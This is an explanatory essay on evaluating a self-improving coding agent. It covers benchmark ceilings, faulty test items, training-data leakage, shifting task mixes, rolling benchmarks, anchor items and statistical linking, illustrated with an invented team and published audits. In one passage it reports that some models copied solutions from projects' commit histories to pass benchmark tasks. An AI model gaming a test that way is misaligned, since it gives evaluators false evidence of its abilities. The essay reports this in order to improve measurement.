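Suppose the invented team continues after month 9, and a later version solves 384 of the 400 tasks, or 96%. The team reads the 16 failures and finds that 12 come from faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer could gain only 1 more point, from the other four tasks.

The team also could not show that such a programmer was better, because four gains are too few to pass the sign test, even with no losses. The benchmark can still show that a version has become worse, but the scores would level off at 97% whether the agent had stopped improving or was improving faster than ever.

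Signs of a ceiling usually appear before a version reaches it. Successive versions gain less, and very different systems get similar scores and fail the same items. Those items may be faulty or very hard, so someone has to read them to tell which.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the problems at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current set has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. A score of 97.6% therefore means that the model solved 40 of the 41, so the next model can improve on it by only one problem.

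The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch removed 7 of the original 50 problems and corrected 12 others in June 2026. But these changes cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had really solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third on the new version.

METR's time horizons have a similar limit in a different form. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so it needs enough long tasks that the model often fails. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the suite is longer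 than 30 hours, according to METR (2026), so the upper part of that interval is extrapolation.

A time horizon can keep rising where an ordinary score would level off at its ceiling, but its confidence interval widens and the choice of fitted curve matters more. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR could show that Mythos was better than Claude Opus 4.5, but not that it was better than the more recent Opus 4.6. Comparing models directly reduces the error a little (METR, 2026), for the same reason that pairing does.

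Adding longer tasks works only for a while. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Another METR update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

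The invented team should therefore include tasks at month 0 that look far too hard for the agent, chosen by how long they take human programmers. The team can also estimate when the agent will reach the benchmark's 97% ceiling. At 14 points every nine months, the agent would get there from 64% in about 21 months, and the team needs harder tasks ready well before then.

Some developers go further and use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open mathematical problems stated in Lean, so that a program can check any proof. These problems have a very high ceiling, and there are no published solutions for a model to memorize. But if V0 and V1 both solve none of them, the set cannot show whether V1 is better. Some of the problems may also be misstated. Fifty of the statements come from Google's Formal Conjectures project, but an AI system wrote the other 18, which may contain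 mistakes because Epoch's staff say they are not Lean experts.

### What a full benchmark can still measure

Developers often retire a benchmark once the best systems reach its ceiling. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined what developers lose by doing so. They used CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a research paper and has to reproduce its results without instructions for running the code. After repairing the benchmark, they tested 20 combinations of models, settings and scaffolds on 39 tasks. One agent solved all 39 and several others solved 38, so accuracy could no longer be used to rank the best agents.

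The agents still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on its "high" reasoning setting each solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The researchers also ran five agents five more times and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of these attempts but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

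The results also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 on its "medium" setting solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the equal totals hid different results on 12 tasks.

In a separate experiment, five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent's help. They took less than half as long with an agent. The true time saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

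A team whose last two versions both reach the ceiling can still compare their costs, their consistency and how much they help people, but these comparisons are separate from the original claim. A version that solves the same 388 tasks for half the money is a better product, but that does not show it can solve harder tasks.

### Faulty items

An item with a test that rejects correct solutions lowers every version's score and makes improvements look smaller. If a share f of the items fail every version regardless of what it does, then

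measured gain = (1 − f) × gain on the sound items

The effect is negligible when f is 3%, as in the invented benchmark, but at 30% a gain of 14 points would appear as 9.8. An item can also accept incomplete solutions or contain a shortcut to the answer, which can make a version look better than it is.

The companies behind three well-known audits chose the items to inspect in different ways, so their headline percentages are not comparable.

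| Benchmark | Items reviewed in depth | How reviewers chose them | Found faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | A model did not solve them consistently | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath, all tiers | AI-assisted review of the full set, then human review | No selection by result | 147 of 350 | 42% |

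*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

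Auditors found faults in 82 of the 138 problems they examined, or 59.4%. The Decoder mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed, but 82 problems are 16% of the full 500. That 16% is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Problems with lenient tests are especially likely to be among those 362, since o3 would have passed them regularly.

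If no system could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the test may have contributed more to the apparent slowdown than the models did.

When OpenAI published this audit in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it has since withdrawn that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, reports that an automated filter examined each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then reviewed only those 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27% of the public tasks), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% falls between the two and excludes any faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks.

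Frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but reviewers in the agent-assisted review flagged all but 531 as broken, and the engineers flagged all but 482. So the best model must have passed at least 56 tasks flagged in the agent-assisted review and at least 105 flagged by the engineers. Some of these passes are probably due to lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

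Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath has the best coverage because it applies to the whole benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Some errors may have escaped both reviews, and not every corrected error would have changed a model's score. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. A team using the old edition could have ranked models fairly well while underestimating all of them.

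Strong agents make some benchmark faults easier to find. In CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as answers that an agent could read from existing files without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

The hypothetical team should therefore read a random sample of its passes as well as its failures. Suppose it checks 60 of the 384 passes and finds three tests that accept incomplete work. That suggests about 19 lenient tests among all the passes, although the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 53. Reading only the 16 failures would have revealed none of them. (Any correction then applies to every version's score, as described earlier.)

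### Solutions that become public

Suppose the team took its tasks from bugs in public repositories. V0 uses a language model that finished training before the developers fixed some of these bugs. Later, the team switches to a newer model whose training data include the fixes and discussions of them. The benchmark's hash still matches, but the agent can now solve some of the tasks partly from memory.

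If the newer model was trained on 60 of the 400 fixes, it might solve 54 of those 60 tasks instead of 38. The extra 16 passes would add 4 percentage points to the apparent improvement. An agent that keeps the same underlying model cannot benefit this way, though it could still find the fixes online if it has internet access.

As part of its evidence of leakage in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that the target model should not have been able to give. A judge model rated the answers, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

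All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. This is strong evidence that those tasks were in the models' training data, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model could reproduce. It found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

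Success on an apparently impossible item is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it probably learned from the release notes.

Evaluators can estimate the effect on scores by comparing items that a model could have seen with similar items that it could not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved, at least once, five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, but eight successes are too few to rule out a small effect.

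METR has a similar check. About 15% of its tasks are public, and it reports that models typically perform about as well on those as on the private ones.

A drop in score from old items to new ones is harder to interpret if the new ones may also be more difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* treats the drop as a check for contamination, but harder tasks could also explain it. Running a model that finished training before the old vulnerabilities became public would help separate the two explanations, because contamination could not cause a drop in its score.

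The hypothetical team could keep 100 tasks private from the start and compare the agent's gain on them with its gain on 300 public tasks of the same type. If about 30% of results changed between versions, the standard error of the difference between the two gains would be about 6 points. A check of this size would reveal only severe leakage, so preventing leakage matters more than testing for it.

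OpenAI recommends protecting published items with a password, or adding a marker string that lets developers filter them out of training data. Private items can leak too, because running them on a hosted model sends them to its provider. METR requires providers of open models to retain no data from its private tasks. A coding task's repository can also contain the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The team should delete all commits after each task's starting point before it freezes the repositories.

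### Tasks that improve faster than the work as a whole

A benchmark with private, sound and difficult items can still measure something too narrow. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. But in its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety, the company reported finding no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

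These findings are compatible because running code is only one part of research. If a task takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A speed-up ratio such as 52x can exaggerate the change in practical value. Suppose that running the training code takes 20% of a project's time. A 3x speed-up removes two thirds of that time and makes the project 1.15 times as fast. A 52x speed-up makes it 1.24 times as fast, and if the code took no time, the project would still be only 1.25 times as fast.

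The research pace itself is hard to measure. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, with some findings redacted. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi also writes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimates differ on whether the pace has doubled, but all are far below 52.

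Success at one kind of work can also be a poor predictor of success at another. METR found that models' time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its usual software and research tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a program can check. Models also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic checks.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A coding benchmark could have shown rapid improvement without revealing either weakness.

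Relying on a single suite makes this problem worse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 of which came from METR's time-horizon program. The collection is not exhaustive, but any bias in METR's choice of tasks would affect nearly three quarters of it.

A narrow benchmark does not always mislead. When Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agents on 19 new tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, every agent scored between 84% and 100%. The agents' ability to reproduce papers evidently carried over to fields that the original benchmark did not cover. The hypothetical team can run a similar check by testing V0 and V3 on a different kind of programming work. If the gain shrinks or disappears, the team should limit its claim to the kind of work in the benchmark.

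### Tasks that grow old

Even a representative sample of tasks becomes less representative as users change what they ask for. People tend to give an agent harder work once they trust it with easy work. New programming tools also create tasks that did not exist at month 0.

Suppose 280 of the hypothetical team's 400 tasks would take a programmer less than an hour and 120 would take longer, the same mix that users requested at month 0. By month 9, longer tasks have grown from 30% of requests to 60%.

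| | Short tasks solved (of 280) | Long tasks solved (of 120) | Success with the month 0 mix | Success with the month 9 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 170 (61%) | 30 (25%) | 50% | 39% |
| V3 | 214 (76%) | 42 (35%) | 64% | 52% |

The frozen benchmark correctly shows that V3 is 14 points better than V0 on the old mix of tasks. But a customer who reads that V3 solves 64% of tasks will be disappointed, because it solves only 52% of the tasks users now send. The users' own records would also be misleading. They would show success rising from 50% to 52% in nine months, and most of the improvement would be missing because the tasks became harder as the agent became better.

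This makes it difficult to judge a recent criticism of benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the company's AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. That is plausible and fits METR's findings. But employees choose which tasks to give the AI, and they may have chosen messier ones as it improved. Measuring tasks by length does not correct for that.

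The invented team can recalculate its scores with the new mix, as in the last column of the table, if the benchmark contains enough of each type of task. Reweighting raises the standard error of V3's score from 2.4 to about 2.8 points, because 120 long tasks now carry 60% of the weight. It cannot help with types of work that the benchmark lacks. To find these, the team can draw 100 recent requests at random every three months and look for similar tasks among the benchmark's 400. If 25 of the requests have no counterpart, the benchmark covers about three quarters of current requests, and the team needs to write new tasks.

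## How a rolling benchmark can mislead, and how to link it to a frozen one

If the invented team writes new tasks every three months to keep up with its users, it will have a rolling benchmark. The tasks will be recent, but each version of the agent will take a different test.

### Why evaluators renew their benchmarks

New tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data, because nobody can train a model on a task that does not exist yet. They can also be harder than the tasks the agent can already solve, and closer to what users currently ask for.

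Ryan Marten argues in Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* that people should maintain benchmarks as they maintain software, by fixing bugs, dropping tasks that every system solves and adding new tasks. Each change to a task gets one of three labels. A "patch" should not meaningfully affect scores, so the old results remain valid. A "minor" change requires regrading the agents' saved work, and a "major" change requires running the agents again. If only 30 of 400 tasks have major changes, updating the results for V0, V1 and V2 takes 90 agent runs instead of 1,200.

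This makes frequent corrections practical, but it depends on someone judging correctly which changes are patches. The designers of the 1986 reading test also thought their changes were minor. Evaluators can check that judgment by rerunning a stored version on a sample of the patched tasks.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a rolling benchmark called Live-kBench, in which agents repair crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every week, a program collects newly reported crashes and keeps the ones it can reproduce. The first edition contains 534 bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Each has a date, so the researchers could compare bugs fixed before January 2025, when the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Pro end, with bugs fixed afterward.

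They gave the model ten attempts at each bug and used a language-model judge to check whether at least one patch had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. At least one did for 72 of 218 older bugs (33.0%) and 83 of 316 newer ones (26.3%). The researchers report an advantage of about 25%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 6.8 percentage points. These counts give a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 15 points. Leakage may well have helped the model on the older bugs, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

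The older bugs could also have been easier, though Huang and colleagues found that the two groups had similar proportions of small and medium fixes, and that 38 of the 46 parts of the kernel in the older group also appeared in the newer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but its training data end in the same month, so its results can't separate the effect of leakage from that of the bugs' age, as results from a model with a different cutoff could.

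DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's official page, presents its tasks as failures from after the training cutoff. But each model has its own cutoff, so if evaluators select bugs by each model's cutoff, they test the models on different tasks. To compare two versions fairly, they should use only tasks newer than both versions' training data.

Evaluators can also renew a benchmark without waiting for new events. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to explore existing tasks and turn them into harder ones, recording the steps of a solution so that others can reproduce it. This makes a benchmark difficult again when scores are near the maximum, but an agent that has not changed should then score lower on the new edition.

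### How a change of mix can reverse a trend

Suppose an agent improves from 70% to 78% on ordinary tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. Meanwhile, the evaluators increase the share of hard tasks in the benchmark from 10% to 40%.

| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | Score with 10% hard tasks | Score with 40% hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 20% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| New version | 78% | 30% | 73.2% | 58.8% |

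The published score falls from 65.0% to 58.8%, although the agent has improved at both kinds of task. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The 6.2-point fall combines an 8.2-point improvement on the old mix with a 14.4-point drop from changing the mix.

Adding easy tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose a benchmark contains 240 ordinary tasks and 160 hard ones, and the old version scores 70% on the ordinary tasks and 20% on the hard ones, or 50.0% overall. The evaluators then add 1,200 program-generated ordinary tasks, which reduces the share of hard tasks from 40% to 10%. A later version does 2 points worse on both kinds, at 68% and 18%, but its published score is 63.0%, a gain of 13 points.

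The fixed category weights described earlier correct for changes in the mix of tasks if every task has a reliable category label. But tasks can also become harder without changing category, and the weights don't correct for that. For example, a "bug fix" in next year's edition may involve ten files instead of two.

Retiring tasks also changes the measured gain, even when both versions take the same edition. Suppose the invented team drops 80 tasks that every version solves. V0's score falls from 200 out of 400 to 120 out of 320, and V3's from 256 out of 400 to 176 out of 320. The gain is still 56 tasks, but it grows from 14 percentage points to 17.5. A team that regularly retires easy tasks could therefore report larger and larger gains from the same progress.

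### Filling each edition with the latest failures

Developers often build new editions of a rolling benchmark from tasks that the current version of the agent failed. An unchanged agent will by chance pass some of the tasks it failed before, as shown earlier. Scores across a series of such editions may also be almost useless for measuring how good the agent has become.

Suppose an agent solves half of its users' tasks, and each new version fixes 40% of the previous version's failures without breaking anything. Its success rate rises from 50% to 70%, then 82%, then 89%, but every new version scores 40% on the edition made from its predecessor's failures. The unchanged but inconsistent agent from the earlier example would score 37.5% on every edition. The two series of scores would look nearly the same, though the first agent has eliminated most of its failures and the second has not improved.

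In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyze what happens when developers also train on these editions. They model a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, and assume a perfect classifier exists. Let ε be the error rate developers can always reach on the current edition. Each round has three steps.

1. The developers train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current edition.
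2. Annotators find all the kinds of example that it gets wrong.
3. The next edition combines the original data and every collection of errors so far, in equal parts.

The final system takes a majority vote of all the classifiers. If ε is zero, no classifier repeats an earlier one's mistakes, so after three rounds at most one classifier is wrong on any example and the majority vote is always right.

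Three rounds also help when ε is above zero. Take ε = 5%, and suppose the original data match the target distribution. The first classifier gets at most 5% of examples wrong. These errors make up half of the second edition, so the second classifier can repeat at most 10% of them, or 0.5% of all examples. Similar calculations give at most 0.75% for mistakes shared by the first and third classifiers, and 1.5% for those shared by the second and third. The vote is therefore wrong on at most 2.75% of examples. This limit is proportional to ε².

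Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many more rounds follow or how the organizers weight the data. With ε = 5%, that minimum is only about 0.03%, so the proof alone does not show that developers would notice the limit in practice.

The limit arises because each earlier part of the data shrinks as a share of the edition as the collections of errors accumulate, so developers can meet their overall error target while doing badly on one part. After nine rounds, the original data make up only a tenth of the next edition, and a classifier with a 5% error rate on that edition could be wrong on half of the original examples. Its score could stay at 95% from edition to edition despite this severe loss of earlier abilities.

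Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 50 times on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They first removed every example that a base classifier got wrong, so that a perfect score was possible. The average error of the majority vote still leveled off above zero on both datasets. The simulations used small models and reweighted existing examples instead of asking people to find new ones, so they are only a rough guide to real benchmarks.

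Wrong labels make the problem worse. If the share of randomly labeled examples is larger than ε, these examples come to make up much of the editions, because no classifier can learn them and annotators keep returning them as errors. Running the three-round process three times and combining the results reduces the error to a multiple of ε³, but requires nine rounds of data collection.

These results depend on the idealized assumption that annotators can find every kind of error. The researchers point out that real annotators will miss some, which makes the negative results stronger but the positive results less certain. The invented team can avoid most of these problems by drawing each edition at random from recent requests and keeping the agent's failures in its regression suite.

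### Running stored versions on new tasks

Educational testers link two tests through questions that appear in both or through people who take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes how language models can serve as the shared test-takers. Having every student answer every question is rarely practical, but a model can answer them all, and its results connect all parts of the benchmark.

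The invented team can link the two benchmarks most simply by running the stored V0 on every new edition. Suppose each edition has 400 tasks sampled from that month's requests, and the requests gradually get harder.

| Month | Version in service | Its score on the new edition | V0's score on the same edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V0 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 3 | V1 | 53% | 47% | +6 points |
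| 6 | V2 | 51% | 43% | +8 points |
| 9 | V3 | 52% | 39% | +13 points |

V3 leads V0 by 13 points on the month 9 edition. Its lead on the frozen benchmark was 14 points, so the gain carries over to current work almost in full. V0's score fell by 11 points, which shows that the tasks became harder. This is why the agent seems to have hardly improved when the third column is read alone.

If V0 had still scored 50% on the month 9 edition, V3 would have led by only 2 points. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 3.7 points, so a 12-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The team would then have to ask whether tasks from the frozen benchmark had leaked, or whether the agent had improved only at the kinds of work that were common at month 0.

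It is better to run old versions on new tasks than new versions on old ones, because V3 may have practiced on last quarter's edition, but V0 cannot have learned from a task written nine months after the team stored V0.

This method fails if the provider withdraws V0's model. The team can then chain comparisons instead, for example by adding V1's lead over V0 in one edition to V3's lead over V1 in a later one. But each link adds random error, and a percentage point on an easy edition may not represent the same progress as a point on a hard one. The team should therefore store several versions that use models from different providers or, better, include at least one model whose weights it holds.

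A stored version can also fail new tasks for reasons unrelated to programming ability. If the month 9 tasks require a tool that V0's software cannot open, V0 will score zero on them, and V3's apparent gain in programming ability may only be a difference in compatibility. The team should read some of V0's failures on each new edition before interpreting the difference in scores.

### Keeping anchor items in every edition

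The team can also keep some tasks the same from one edition to the next. If these *anchor items* make up 100 of the 400 tasks, the team can compare V0's old results on them with V3's new results, even when V0 no longer runs. If V3 does better on the anchors but not on the edition as a whole, the other tasks have probably become harder.

Comparing V0 and V3 on 100 tasks instead of 400 doubles the standard error of the gain from about 2.65 points to 5.3, so a gain of 14 points would have a 95% interval from about 4 to 24. The anchors should also cover the whole range of difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that anchors chosen with one group of models may estimate a future model's ability poorly if it lies outside that group's range. The paper's method generates new items near the limit of such a model's ability and places them on the existing difficulty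 scale.

Leaked anchors are especially damaging because the team uses them to interpret all the other scores. Suppose V3 is no better than V0, and both would score 50% on any fresh set of tasks from either edition. But solutions to the anchors have leaked, so V3 scores 60% on them. The team would conclude that the agent had improved by 10 points and that the new tasks were 10 points harder. Both conclusions would be wrong, and the second would make the first look more convincing.

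Repeated use exposes anchors more than other tasks, so the team must keep them out of development when it releases the rest of an old edition. It can also look for anchors whose results have changed far more than those of similar tasks. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for the Duolingo English Test, whose question pool changes constantly. The procedure fits a provisional link between two periods, removes the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeats this up to five times.

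They require only that changes in the anchors' difficulty balance out across the set, since it would be unrealistic to expect every anchor to keep exactly the same difficulty. They also estimate the link many times from plausible values of the item difficulties, so that the final results reflect uncertainty about the link. A team that treats its link as exact will report intervals that are too narrow.

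Automatic removal is riskier for a self-improving agent. If V3 has learned to use a build tool, the anchors that need this tool will become much easier for it, and their results will look unusual. Removing those anchors would hide part of the agent's improvement. Someone should read the flagged tasks and look for evidence of a leak before removing any of them.

### Estimating difficulty and ability on one scale

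Statistical models can connect many tests at once. In *item response theory*, a system's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. For system m and benchmark b, their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the system's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

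The model can recover an improvement hidden by a change in the task mix. In the example with ordinary and hard tasks, if α is 1 and each category is treated as a separate benchmark, the rise from 70% to 78% on ordinary tasks corresponds to an ability gain of 0.42 units, and the rise from 20% to 30% on hard tasks to a gain of 0.54. Both estimates show progress, although the combined score fell by 6.2 points.

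Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. No model needed a score on every benchmark, because overlapping results connected the models. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index.

The overlap is essential. Suppose only V0 took the first edition, only V3 took the second, and the editions had no tasks in common. Adding one unit to both V3's ability and the second edition's difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, so no statistical method could show from the scores whether V3 was better than V0 and took a harder test, or was equally good and took an equally hard one.

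Even with enough overlap, one number may not describe a system's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. A self-improving agent may become just as uneven. If it gets much better at fixing bugs and slightly worse at adding features, its estimated ability will rise when an edition includes more bug-fixing tasks. The statistical model is also less reliable on tests that nearly every system fails, and the researchers think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

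Habba, Itzhak and colleagues warn in *Growing Pains* that estimating all the difficulties again when adding a new edition can shift the scale and make old ability scores incomparable with new ones. They instead keep the difficulties of earlier anchors fixed and estimate only those of the new items. In tests on two collections of benchmarks with about 400 models each, 100 anchors per dataset predicted a model's full score to within 2–3 percentage points on average.

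An error of that size is acceptable for ranking very different models, but it is as large as the invented agent's gain between months 3 and 6. The statistical model also added little when each dataset had as many as 100 anchors. On one collection, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.94 with the model and 0.91 with a simple average over 100 random questions. On the other, it was 0.98 with both methods.

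Reliable estimates of task difficulty also need many systems. On one of the collections, 25 reference models gave unstable results, and about 100 were necessary. Jewsbury and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each three-month period. The invented team has four versions of one agent, which are too few and far too similar for estimating the difficulty of 400 tasks. Unless the team can run dozens of other models on its tasks, it will learn more from testing V0 on each new edition.

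### How few systems link published benchmarks

Costa's August 2026 audit also shows how weak the links between published benchmarks can be. METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, so a change to METR's test suite affects most of them at once.

METR changed its suite in January 2026, and Costa examined such a link using the seven systems that had results on both editions. If the new suite had raised or lowered every time horizon by the same factor, a line through the results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a model with ten times another's horizon on the old suite would have about 16 times its horizon on the new one, so a single conversion factor would distort the trend.

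Costa also compared the knowledge test MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had scores on both. The slope was 0.98, close to a constant shift, with a transformation suited to percentages, but 1.31 with the raw percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. Whether the two tests appeared to measure progress at the same rate therefore depended on the analyst's choice of scale.

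Neither link was precise. With six or seven systems, the analysis could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a departure of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, assuming similar noise and range of scores. Costa recommends planning the overlap in advance, with systems from different families and across the whole range of scores. The systems in this audit were a selected sample, and the calculation treats the old scores as exact, so the particular slopes matter less than the small number of systems behind them.

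### Using a frozen and a rolling benchmark together

The hypothetical team can use its sealed benchmark of 400 tasks to measure change and a rolling benchmark to measure how well the agent handles current work. Every three months, the team draws 400 recent requests at random, regardless of whether the agent solved them, and checks that they are newer than the training data of every version it will test. It then runs the current version and V0 on both benchmarks. At month 9, this takes 1,600 runs if each version attempts each task once.

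Once the team has finished measuring with an old edition, its tasks, except any anchors, can become development data. The improvement process can then learn from recent failures without access to the frozen benchmark. The team has to write down how it samples requests and keep to that procedure, because changing the sampling also changes the test.

Users mainly care about how the current version scores on current tasks, so the team should report both that score and the lead over V0. In the table below, a score "rises" if the interval for its change since month 0 lies above zero. The rolling score is the current version's result on the latest edition, before any adjustment for difficulty.

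| Frozen score | Rolling score | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent has improved on old and current work; or the frozen tasks have leaked and the rolling tasks have become easier | Run V0 on the latest edition and compare the two gains |
| Rises | Does not rise | Current tasks have become harder; the agent has improved only at older kinds of work; frozen tasks have leaked | Run V0 on the latest edition. If its score has fallen, the tasks are harder. If not, compare results by type of task and search for leaks |
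| Does not rise | Rises | Current tasks have become easier; the frozen benchmark is nearly full or has many faulty items; the agent has learned kinds of work that the frozen benchmark lacks | Run V0 on the latest edition, read the remaining frozen failures, and look for types of task that appear only in the rolling benchmark |
| Does not rise | Does not rise | The agent has not improved; the gain is too small to detect; the running conditions have become worse; a full frozen benchmark and harder current tasks both hide a gain | Rerun V0 on the frozen benchmark, run both versions on the latest edition, and check whether the intervals exclude a useful gain |

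At month 9, the invented agent fits the second row. Its frozen score has risen by 14 points, while its rolling score has moved from 50% to 52%, which is well within the margin of error for two separate samples. V0's score fell to 39% on the latest edition, which suggests that the tasks got harder. V3 scored 13 points higher than V0 on that edition, so a leak is unlikely to explain most of the frozen gain.

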